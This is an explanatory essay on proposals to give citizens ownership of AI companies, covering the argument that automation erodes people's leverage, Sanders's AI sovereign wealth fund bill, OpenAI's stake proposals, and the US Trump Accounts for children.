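# Broad public ownership of AI and the leverage of citizens

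## Why would ownership matter if human work lost its value?

Proposals for broad public ownership of AI would give most citizens a stake in the companies and machines that do the work in an automated economy. A government could run an investment fund on everyone's behalf or put shares in each person's own account. AI developers could also promise the public part of their future profits. Supporters usually argue first that people who lose their wages will need another source of income. Many also make a political argument that people whose work nobody needs may lose their leverage over governments and companies, and that ownership might restore some of it. A scheme could provide enough income without restoring that leverage.

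### What work has given people besides wages

Leverage is the ability to harm a government or company that ignores you, or to block what it wants to do. Workers have it because an employer loses output every day they strike and can end the loss by conceding something. Strikers can get more when they are harder to replace, so a machine that does the same job for less weakens them even if the law still protects the right to strike.

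*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a general argument on cases like this one. According to the paper, people keep economies and states roughly in line with what they want in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence without trying, because firms and governments need human labour and thought to function, and so have reasons to keep people fed, educated and cooperative. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. Labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of that output. Most consumers have money to spend because they work, so a collapse in wages would weaken boycotts as well as strikes.

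Taxes work in a similar way, because a government that lives off its people's earnings loses revenue when they are sick, untrained or unwilling to pay. Kulveit and colleagues write that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". The usual comparison is with rentier states, which draw most of their revenue from a resource such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that a model processes), cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for a good deal of public spending. But both countries show that a government can hand out money for decades to people who have little say over it. Norway is rich in oil and democratic, so the source of a government's revenue does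 not by itself determine how much say its citizens have.

Rulers who want to hold power against the wishes of most people also need soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and these can refuse. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that military AI could let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, presents the historical version of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry made it worthwhile to give workers skills and conditions that also helped them to organise. Large groups of literate people living close together in cities could strike more easily if the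 state denied them political representation. If that is why democracy spread, the end of human work could undo it.

This argument depends on how far automation goes. If machines did half of today's work, people would keep much of their bargaining power, at least in the jobs that remained. The argument applies fully only if machines can replace people cheaply in nearly everything, including policing and war. Even then, citizens might keep their right to vote, but they would lose the ability to impose serious consequences on a government that ignored the result.

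### The proposal

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers as wages. If machines did nearly all the work, the capital share would approach the whole of national income, and only people who owned assets would have an income of their own. Today that would be a small group. The proposal would make most citizens owners of capital, preferably before their labour loses its value, so that the group able to defend its interests stays large. Owners would then form a constituency, a group with a shared interest that is large or organised enough for politicians to take into account.

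In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Noema Magazine editor Gardels calls broad public ownership of AI "pre-distribution", in contrast to redistribution, in which the state taxes the winners and passes the money on. He objects that redistribution moves income each year but leaves ownership as concentrated as before. Pre-distribution has moved quickly from essays into bills in the US Congress and offers from AI companies.

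Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous, and perhaps grow richer in absolute terms, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. They list capital ownership, along with government redistribution and basic income schemes, among the things that might keep people prosperous in that world. On this view, a citizen with shares may have no more power than one with a monthly cheque, though that depends on what rights the shares carry.

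### Three rights in a share

An ordinary company share gives its holder three rights. The first is a right to income, which comes as dividends when the company pays out profits and as a higher share price when it reinvests them. The second is a vote on who sits on the board of directors and on major decisions such as mergers. The third is title, the legally protected ownership of the share itself, which lets the holder keep it, sell it, leave it to heirs or go to court if somebody takes it.

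Income alone gives people little leverage. Money helps them organise, pay lawyers and support candidates, but a dividend doesn't give shareholders the power that workers have in a strike. A strike reduces the employer's output, but when a dividend stops, the company keeps the cash and the shareholder loses the income.

The vote is closer to the leverage workers had, because enough votes can block a decision or remove the people who made it. But non-voting shares carry only the economic rights. Shareholders who keep their votes can also lose influence through dilution, when a company issues new shares to other people and the existing holders own a smaller percentage.

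Citizens who hold title to a share in their own name have a better legal defence against revocation than those who are only on a list of beneficiaries. Revocation can include any act that ends or hollows out a citizen's claim, from cutting a dividend to seizing the asset. The defence depends on the courts, and economists disagree about whether property rights would survive full automation. The right to sell creates a separate problem, because citizens may sell their shares in the first bad month and own nothing afterwards, but a ban on selling would give them less than full ownership.

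Many schemes pass on one of these rights and withhold the others. The next sections assess each right against the evidence.

### A scale of control

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. Their scale has five steps.

Philanthropy is at the bottom of the scale. The owners of the machines give away some of their income, and the recipients control nothing. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this. A windfall pledge is a promise by an AI developer or its owners to give away part of very large future profits or wealth. It is also near the bottom unless something makes the promise binding.

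Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, with no ownership attached. It gives citizens more control than philanthropy does, because they elect the people who set the payment, and those people can tax and regulate the companies that do business in their territory. This control is indirect, and a company can escape some of it by moving abroad.

The next step is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. When the state holds it for all citizens and may pay them a dividend, it is also called a citizens' wealth fund or public wealth fund. As a shareholder as well as a legislator, the state can vote on how the company is run and collect dividends wherever the company operates, so relocating no longer puts the company out of reach. Citizens still act only through their government, which decides what to do with the money. Alaska's fund pays dividends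 to residents, while Norway's pays for public services.

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each citizen their own capital assets, such as shares in AI companies or units in an index fund, which holds a little of every company in a market. Dividends go directly to the citizen instead of through the state, and so do votes if the shares carry them. But a person who owns fund units usually leaves the voting to the fund's manager.

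The top step adds physical control. Each citizen would own a valuable piece of equipment, fitted with a device that let its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that these "kill switches" might sound cartoonish and that a bad version would carry immense risks, but they include the idea to show the principle at its limit. Of the five steps, only this one would let people switch off machines as strikers withdraw their labour, immediately hurting the rest of the economy, before any court or parliament had acted.

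Trammell and Ho point out that the middle steps could be ordered differently. A democratically run fund that holds a large block of shares and votes them aggressively might give citizens more control over companies than millions of separate accounts would. A fund concentrates the votes but leaves title with the state, whereas personal accounts give citizens title but scatter the votes. A designer who wants both citizen title and concentrated votes has to find a way for small owners to act together, or a way to stop a government from treating the fund as its own. Trammell and Ho also mention new kinds of ownership, such as one that would let minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy.

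One objection to everything above UBI on the scale is that people who want shares could buy them with their cash payments. Trammell and Ho offer three replies. First, people who grew up living on wages and trusting the state might save too little or invest badly. Second, large investors have advantages that small ones lack, such as access to companies whose shares do not trade publicly, so a fund might invest on people's behalf more cheaply. Third, if concentrated ownership lets the richest people dominate politics, each person who keeps a share protects their neighbours a little as well as themselves. People deciding whether to sell have no reason to count the benefit to their neighbours, so left to themselves they would probably hold too little.

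### Who owns shares now

The United States already has a form of mass share ownership. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances held stock in some form, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% held shares directly.

This value is unevenly distributed. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) gives the newest official figures, for the second quarter of 2026. The richest 1% of households held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, and the bottom half held 0.6%. The table shows a breakdown from one quarter earlier that includes the groups in between, using the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series for households between the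 middle and the top tenth and its matching series for the bottom 50%. It compares these shares with the figures for all household wealth in Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

| US households, ranked by wealth | Share of equities and fund shares, first quarter of 2026 | Share of all household wealth, second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 87.3% | 68.9% |
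| Next 40% | 11.6% | 28.8% |
| Bottom 50% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 0.6% for the bottom half may come from a revision of the data, so it is not good evidence that poorer households sold stocks in the spring. The long decline of the middle group is clearer. Its share of equities was 17.2% in 1989, peaked at 21.2% in 2002 and has stayed below 13% since 2014. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American Families* (Liverance, 2026) notes that these figures cover only stocks outside retirement accounts. Many middle-income families hold most of their stock inside such accounts, so including them would probably make ownership look somewhat less unequal. Gardels puts the top 10% at 93% of all equities but gives no source, so the Federal Reserve's figure is safer to use.

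A majority of American families own some shares, but very few own enough to live on. Among families with direct holdings, the median was $30,000 in 2025, and a few huge portfolios pulled the average up to $524,300. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) gives the latest figure for poorer families, a 2022 median of $12,600 for the bottom half by income, counting stock held in any form. If an owner can draw 4% a year without running the holding down, $30,000 yields $1,200 a year and $12,600 yields about $500. An income of $40,000 would take $1 million in stocks, and Liverance calculates that a household with that much is wealthier than about four in five American families, counting everything they own.

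An AI boom could raise these sums a great deal. If share prices rose tenfold, the $30,000 holding would become $300,000 and yield $12,000 a year at the same rate. But the richest 1% would still own half the market, and the 44% of families with no stock would still have none.

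## What would a public fund holding AI shares look like?

A public fund would give families who own no stock a stake in AI companies without requiring them to buy or manage shares. Several such plans appeared in the United States in 2026. They differ most in how large a stake the public would get and whether anyone would vote the shares on its behalf.

### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. Its main idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that developers of generative AI make a one-time tax payment in their own shares instead of cash. According to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, the professors prefer this to a higher income tax partly because it reaches foreign investors and companies with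 unusual governance structures. It would also reach the many AI firms that lose money and so have no profits to tax.

American law has some precedent for taxes in kind. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, argue that the same rule covers shares. But a court might treat shares differently because, unlike oyster shells, they carry some control over the company that pays the tax.

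The tax works through dilution. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would create 100 new shares and give them all to the Treasury, leaving half of the 200 shares in public hands. Somebody who held ten of the original shares would see their stake fall from 10% to 5%. No cash enters or leaves the company, so its total value should stay about the same. Each share should therefore lose about half its value, which means that the existing shareholders in effect pay the tax.

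Sanders's text also protects the public stake from later dilution. Whenever the company issued more shares, whether to raise money or to pay employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. It could not refuse because its own rules cap the number of shares or require a shareholder vote.

The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, including the special shares with extra votes that founders of technology companies often hold. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each. The founders have 100 of the 190 votes and control the company. After the tax, the Treasury would have 190 of 380 votes, and the founders' share of the votes would fall from 53% to 26%. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

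The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This definition is broader than Sanders's description of his targets as the largest AI companies. It would also cover chipmakers and manufacturers of factory robots that use AI to work partly on their own.

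Many of the biggest AI developers also have other businesses, such as Google's advertising and Amazon's shop. Sanders would give these companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, which is very little time for a break-up of this size. Only the AI part would owe the tax. The new AI company could not own shares in other kinds of business, lend to them, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them, and no entity in another line of business could hold its shares. Read literally, that last condition would stop Microsoft's remaining software business from keeping its stake in OpenAI.

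### Who would vote the public's shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (for four seats) and the Speaker of the House (for three). Besides the chair and vice-chair, the commission would have five members: one representing labour, one representing public safety or national security, and one each with experience in running large funds, in AI and in privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

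The bill has fairly strict rules on conflicts of interest. Commissioners could not own AI shares. They could not have worked for a covered company in the two years before their appointment, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modelled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and as protected from political pressure. It looks less protected than the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times, so a president normally chooses only a few of them. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, and because the first seven would take office at about the same time, their terms would also end at about the same time. Sanders's office speaks of bipartisan lists, but the majority leaders in each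 chamber would write them. They would have to consult the minority on five of the seven seats but would not have to follow its advice.

The commission would place representatives on each company's board, as many as the fund's shares entitled it to elect. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Earning a high return is not on that list. The fund's directors could pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months.

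This would create real leverage, but citizens could use it only indirectly, by electing the president and Congress who choose the commissioners.

### What OpenAI and Trump have proposed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested taking shares from companies five years before Sanders did. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a national fund that would tax companies above a certain valuation. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the rate as 2.5% of market value each year, "payable in shares transferred to the fund". If the public kept all of these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Altman's tax would therefore eventually take as much as Sanders's, but it would give investors decades to adjust. Altman also wanted adults to receive cash and some of the shares,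 which would have moved part of the ownership from the state to citizens.

OpenAI's own plan is vaguer. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which the company published in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and describes all of its policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In the passage that Gardels quotes, the fund would invest in a range of long-term assets, including both AI companies and firms that use AI, and "could" distribute its returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would decide together where the initial money comes from. The passage does not cover voting.

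The wider spread of investments is an important difference from Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies. Spreading the money makes a fund safer but may make it worse insurance against losing work. If AI takes over most jobs, shares in AI companies will probably do well just as wages fall. If AI disappoints, the shares will lose value but people will keep their jobs. So a fund of AI shares would tend to pay out most when people most needed the money. This assumes that AI developers keep the profits. If competition drives down the price of AI, the gains will go to the companies that use it and to their customers, and a broader fund would receive more of those gains.

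In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a more specific plan, in which it and other leading American developers would each give the US government a 5% stake. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) values the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March. OpenAI executives suggested modelling the fund on Alaska's, with a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions another possibility, putting the shares into the federal investment accounts known as Trump accounts.

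President Donald Trump likes the general idea. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), OpenAI first approached the White House more than a year before the report, and Trump said in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". He has also talked of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public, which would become "a partner", but he has not said whether the partnership would include votes. Under Trump, the government has already taken stakes in several companies, including almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion.

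Some observers doubt that sharing wealth is the main purpose of the offer. Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt or a move to win the administration's favour. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. OpenAI had an obvious reason to want goodwill, because when the talks became public, the White House had just asked it to limit the launch of a new model to a small group of approved partners.

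The findings in Sanders's bill list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund. That overstates their agreement. Musk has called for the federal government to send everyone cheques, but not for a fund to pay for them. Anthropic's policy ideas do include national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, but as an option for a future in which AI changes the economy very quickly. In a June essay quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI displaces a large amount of labour and permanently lowers demand for it. The quoted passage lists a tax-funded universal basic income and capital accounts for everyone as ways to provide that support.

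In 2018, before the current AI boom, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, proposed a citizens' fund for the UK that would pay each person £10,000 at age 25. A single payment could cover a training course or part of a deposit on a home, which a small yearly dividend could not. But young people who had spent it would have no further stake in the fund.

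In August, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". However, the three current American plans agree on little beyond this principle.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's policy paper | Reported 5% offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the public gets shares | Compulsory tax, paid in new shares | Left for governments and companies to decide | Companies agree to give them |
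| Size of the stake | 50% of each covered company | Not stated | 5% of each company that takes part |
| Who holds title | A federal fund | A public fund | A federal fund, or perhaps household accounts |
| Who votes | A seven-member commission | Not stated | No terms published |
| Can the fund sell? | Payouts may not require a sale | Not stated | No terms published |
| What citizens receive | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, in cash or services | Possibly the fund's returns, in cash | Perhaps a yearly dividend |

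### How much would people receive?

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of about 342 million people. This is close to the $1,000 that Alaska's fund paid each resident in 2025. A family of four would get about $4,100 a year, which would be useful but far from enough to replace wages. Paying everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate would require a fund almost twelve times as large.

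Smaller stakes bring in very little. If the fund owns half of the companies and is worth $7 trillion, the companies together are worth about $14 trillion. The next table shows the same calculation for a 5% stake in all of them and for a 5% stake in OpenAI alone. The last column shows what each person would get if the fund could pay out only 1% of its value.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Per person at a 5% payout | Per person at a 1% payout |
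| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of all covered companies | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $205 |
| 5% of all covered companies | $700 billion | $100 | $20 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | $1 |

The 1% column may be closer to what the fund could afford at first. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders, but according to Roll Call, he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. A company also has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to pay the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay private shareholders another $350 billion. The total, $700 billion a year, would be 5% of the companies' value. Large American companies have recently paid dividends of a little over 1% of their value on average, and fast-growing technology companies often pay none.

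The fund's directors could press for bigger dividends. But AI companies are spending heavily on data centres, and money paid to shareholders can't be spent on those. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, but a fund that didn't sell would receive none of it. If the fund owned 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company bought back 20 from private investors, the fund's share of the votes would rise from 50% to 56%, with no cash coming in.

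Selling shares is the other way to raise cash, and the bill's supporters seem to disagree about it. Roll Call reports that the fund would not be allowed to sell. The bill itself provides only that no payout may "require" a sale, which might leave the commission free to sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell shares regularly to raise revenue, and they think this would not weaken its influence over the companies. That can't stay true for long, because a fund that began with 50% and sold a twentieth of its remaining shares every year would own about 30% after ten years and could no longer block decisions on its own.

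Even if the fund had the cash, it would not pay anyone automatically. The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, but under American budget law Congress would still have to pass a separate law to release the money. It could then divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing, so spending more on services would leave less for payments. Citizens would therefore have no legal right to $1,000 or any other fixed sum.

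The $7 trillion figure also dates from June, before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If the companies lost a quarter of their value, the payment would drop to about $770 even at the full 5%. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose an investment. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on the payment would receive less.

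In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a newsletter article critical of both Sanders and Trump, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very unlike the industries behind funds such as Norway's and Alaska's. One difference is that those funds invest oil money in many other things, so a fall in the oil price does limited damage to what they have already saved. Sanders's fund would keep its money in AI, the industry it came from.

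### Competition and investment

The American Action Forum argues that the bill would weaken competition by putting people with the same instructions on the boards of rival companies. US law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by barring the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate how companies in the same market compete. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since all the fund's directors would be working towards the same goals.

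The clause may also hinder Sanders's own aim, since he has said of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". If the commission voted to delay new models at one company, that company would fall behind its rivals, so it would make more sense to delay them at every company. But that looks a lot like coordinating competitive conduct, and a court could reasonably decide that the bill forbids it.

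The Forum also predicts favouritism. Companies might use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out, and suppliers might win contracts through their ties to the White House instead of the quality of their products. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules and published votes would make some of this easier to spot. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Both sides can point to experience with state shareholders in other industries, which a later section examines.

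The rule about new shares may do more damage to investment than the original tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, with private shareholders and the fund each holding $50 billion. To raise $10 billion from a new investor, it has to give the investor shares worth $10 billion and give the fund the same number for free. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the investor has $10 billion, the fund $55 billion and the older private shareholders $45 billion. The older private shareholders have lost $5 billion to bring in $10 billion, so they would agree only if they expected the new money to earn a very high return. Loans don't count as equity under the bill, so companies would probably borrow more instead, which would leave them more exposed in a downturn.

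The threshold creates another problem. A company with $199 million in yearly AI revenue would owe nothing, and one with $201 million would owe half of its equity. The bill counts businesses under common control as one, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by splitting itself into pieces. It could still turn away customers for a while to stay under the threshold, or sell itself to a larger company that had already paid. Sanders calls the tax "one-time", and each existing company would make the main payment only once. But investors in every new AI company would know that they would lose half of what they owned if it succeeded. Phasing in the tax gradually would remove the sudden jump at the threshold, but investors would still expect that loss.

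The Center Square, a news service, quoted an analyst who called the bill "nutty" and other critics who said it would drive AI companies offshore. Sanders anticipated this. Under his bill, the tax authorities would usually keep treating an American AI company as American if it moved abroad but kept mostly the same shareholders, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it still did substantial business there. This would make it hard for existing companies to avoid the bill by moving abroad, but would do less to stop researchers from leaving to start a company in another country.

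Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer the business case against the tax by comparing the tax with what companies already face. They point out that orders from the executive branch recently forced Anthropic to take one of its models offline at short notice. They think a tax written into law, with the same rules for every company, would be more predictable than a series of private deals with whoever is president. That is a fair point about private deals, but many investors would presumably prefer no public stake to either option.

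Sanders himself does not regard slower development as a drawback. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI, and that commissioners could stop decisions that would eliminate large numbers of jobs. The Forum considers that power the bill's main drawback. Evidence could settle part of their disagreement about how businesses would respond to the tax. But they also disagree about whether anyone should have the power to slow AI down, which estimates of lost investment cannot resolve.

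### Votes by law or money by agreement

A stake that companies give voluntarily would avoid most of these economic objections, because it would be smaller and investors would know about it in advance. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz think it would give the public almost no control. They expect a deal between Trump and Altman to produce non-voting shares, or a contract for part of the revenue, with "passive financial upside in place of any democratic say". They add that this president or the next could undo such a contract without asking the public. They also call the approach a form of corruption, in which AI companies bribe Trump to hold back regulation.

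These predictions come from two people who designed the rival scheme, and nobody has published the terms of a deal. The prediction about votes is still plausible. When the government took its Intel shares, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A company that offers 5% of itself hoping for better relations with the government has little reason to offer influence as well. Even if the shares carried votes, 5% would rarely be enough to block anything.

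Their point about permanence is weaker. A later Congress could repeal Sanders's Act and sell or return the shares, just as a later president could cancel a contract. Repeal would happen in public and need a majority in both chambers, so a statute offers more protection than a contract, but less than a reader of their essay might suppose.

One possible advantage of the 5% stake for citizens is that the government would have less to lose by regulating AI companies. A government that owned half of the industry would have a strong financial interest in its profits and might hesitate to regulate it. But Axios points out that even a 5% stake would give the administration a vested interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

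### The bill and the talks in December 2026

The Senate sent Sanders's bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, showed no further action and no sponsor besides Sanders as of August. Roll Call judged from the start that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

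The talks between OpenAI and the administration appear to have produced no agreement. Reports in July called them very preliminary and left it unclear whether other AI developers supported the plan. In October Cameron still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. Trump took the Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking, which does not obviously cover AI developers. Axios and NBC Palm Springs report that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress.

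## What happens when every citizen is given shares directly?

Universal basic capital (UBC) would give citizens legal ownership of shares, while the funds that Sanders and OpenAI have proposed would leave ownership with the state. How much citizens gain from owning shares directly depends on what their accounts may hold, who votes the shares, and whether citizens can sell them.

### Berggruen and Gardels's proposal

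In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels note that poorer families have few savings, middle-class families mostly own their homes, and rich families own businesses. The economist Thomas Piketty has argued that when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate, the owners of capital pull further ahead. Berggruen and Gardels think that universal basic capital, unlike a basic income, would let everyone earn that higher return.

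This is a little unfair to basic income. A capital tax large enough to pay for a basic income would also lower the return owners keep, and recipients could save some of the money. Berggruen and Gardels also complain that a basic income divides society into givers and takers, but somebody has to pay for the first deposit in a UBC account too.

One of several proposed ways to pay for this is a Californian tax of 1% on the revenue that large companies earn in the state from online marketplaces, targeted advertising and sales of personal data. Consultants estimated that the tax would have raised $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures. California has about 30 million adults, so each would have received about $14 a year. The tax would raise more today, but it would need to be many times larger to matter to anyone's income.

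The government could also open the savings plan for federal employees to everyone and add 1% to whatever people put in. Berggruen and Gardels accept that this mainly helps people who can already save, and they cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings. They therefore want public seed money as well, perhaps as an interest-free loan of $1,000 that the account holder repays after 18 years.

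Their best existing example is Australia's superannuation system, which requires employers to pay into workers' retirement accounts and now holds about $4.2 trillion. Australians can build up capital this way while they have jobs, but the system would do nothing for somebody who came of age after the jobs had gone.

Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, suggests a much bigger source of money, a yearly levy of 1% of the market value of the largest technology companies, payable in shares. If those companies were worth $20 trillion, the levy would raise $200 billion a year. That could give about $55,000 to each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in America each year, or less than $600 to each person if it were spread over the whole population.

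Gardels also reports an idea from a meeting with technology executives. Each year, large listed companies would give a national fund shares worth 2% of their value, and every adult who votes in elections would get an account that tracks the stock market. Nobody could withdraw the money for at least 20 years. The accounts would hold a "synthetic security", a claim that follows the price of shares without being a share, so citizens would probably have no vote in the companies. If people lose the asset when they don't vote in elections, the government has to decide who has qualified, which is a worrying power to give to politicians seeking re-election.

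### The American children's accounts

The United States already has a limited version of UBC. Congress created Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, in 2025, and they opened on July 4, 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, who promoted them, described the aim as "making every child and every American a capitalist" (White House, *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony*, 2026).

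Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account, but the government's $1,000 goes only to citizens born from 2025 through 2028, according to the IRS (2026), the US tax authority. Berggruen and Gardels wrongly say it goes to every child under eight. The same mistake may explain why Gardels estimates the cost at $30 billion a year, when giving $1,000 to each newborn would cost less than $4 billion.

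Greene's *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that the Treasury automatically enrolled 60 million children on October 1, bringing the total to 70 million. To receive the $1,000 for an enrolled child, a parent must still claim the account through an app, as *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) describes, and request the payment separately. EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal calculation that about 1.7 million children, roughly a quarter of those eligible, had received the payment by early December. In a September survey, 55% of eligible parents had heard of the accounts and 5% had opened one.

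By December 1, more than 27 million accounts held a total of over $9 billion, an average of about $330 each. The other 43 million or so were presumably empty. Philanthropists gave $2.6 billion of the first $4.5 billion, the government gave $1.3 billion, and family and friends gave a little over $600 million.

Until the end of the year in which a child turns 17, the money can go only into funds that track an index of mainly American shares, charge no more than 0.1% a year and do not borrow to increase their returns. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run the first five approved funds and vote the shares those funds hold, so a programme meant to make children owners gives these firms more votes.

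Families generally can't withdraw anything during this period, according to EY (2025). After that, the account follows the ordinary rules for individual retirement accounts. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of Notice 2025-68* (2025) notes that an early withdrawal may bring a 10% tax on top of income tax. An 18-year-old can still empty the account, though the tax discourages it.

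### What $1,000 becomes

A $1,000 deposit would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years at 5% a year, or about $3,400 at 7%. The official American poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025, so the account would cover between eight and eleven weeks at the poverty line. If prices rose by 2.5% a year over those 18 years, $3,400 would buy only what about $2,200 buys today. Under the loan version, the young adult would also have to pay back the original $1,000.

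An AI boom would help, but the income would still be small. At a return of 20% a year, $1,000 invested at birth would grow to about $26,600 after 18 years. Drawing 4% of that each year would give an income of about $1,060. At a return of 7% a year, a child would need about $296,000 at birth to have $1 million at 18.

Extra contributions matter far more than the government's $1,000 deposit. Family, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. The IRS exempts the government's deposit and certain gifts from charities and public bodies from that limit. With a 7% return, a child whose family contributed the full $5,000 every year would have about $173,000 at 18, around 50 times as much as a child with only the government's deposit. The accounts could therefore widen the gap in share ownership they are supposed to narrow, unless public deposits are larger.

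### Shares that families can't refuse or sell

In 2026 the Treasury added an exception to the index-fund rule that lets wealthy donors give shares in a single company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns his AI company, xAI, so its shares are partly a stake in AI. In July SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, pledged one share each to more than two million children. In October Musk promised one to every child in America. In November SpaceX said that it would give one share to every active Trump Account and that Musk would match the donation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*).

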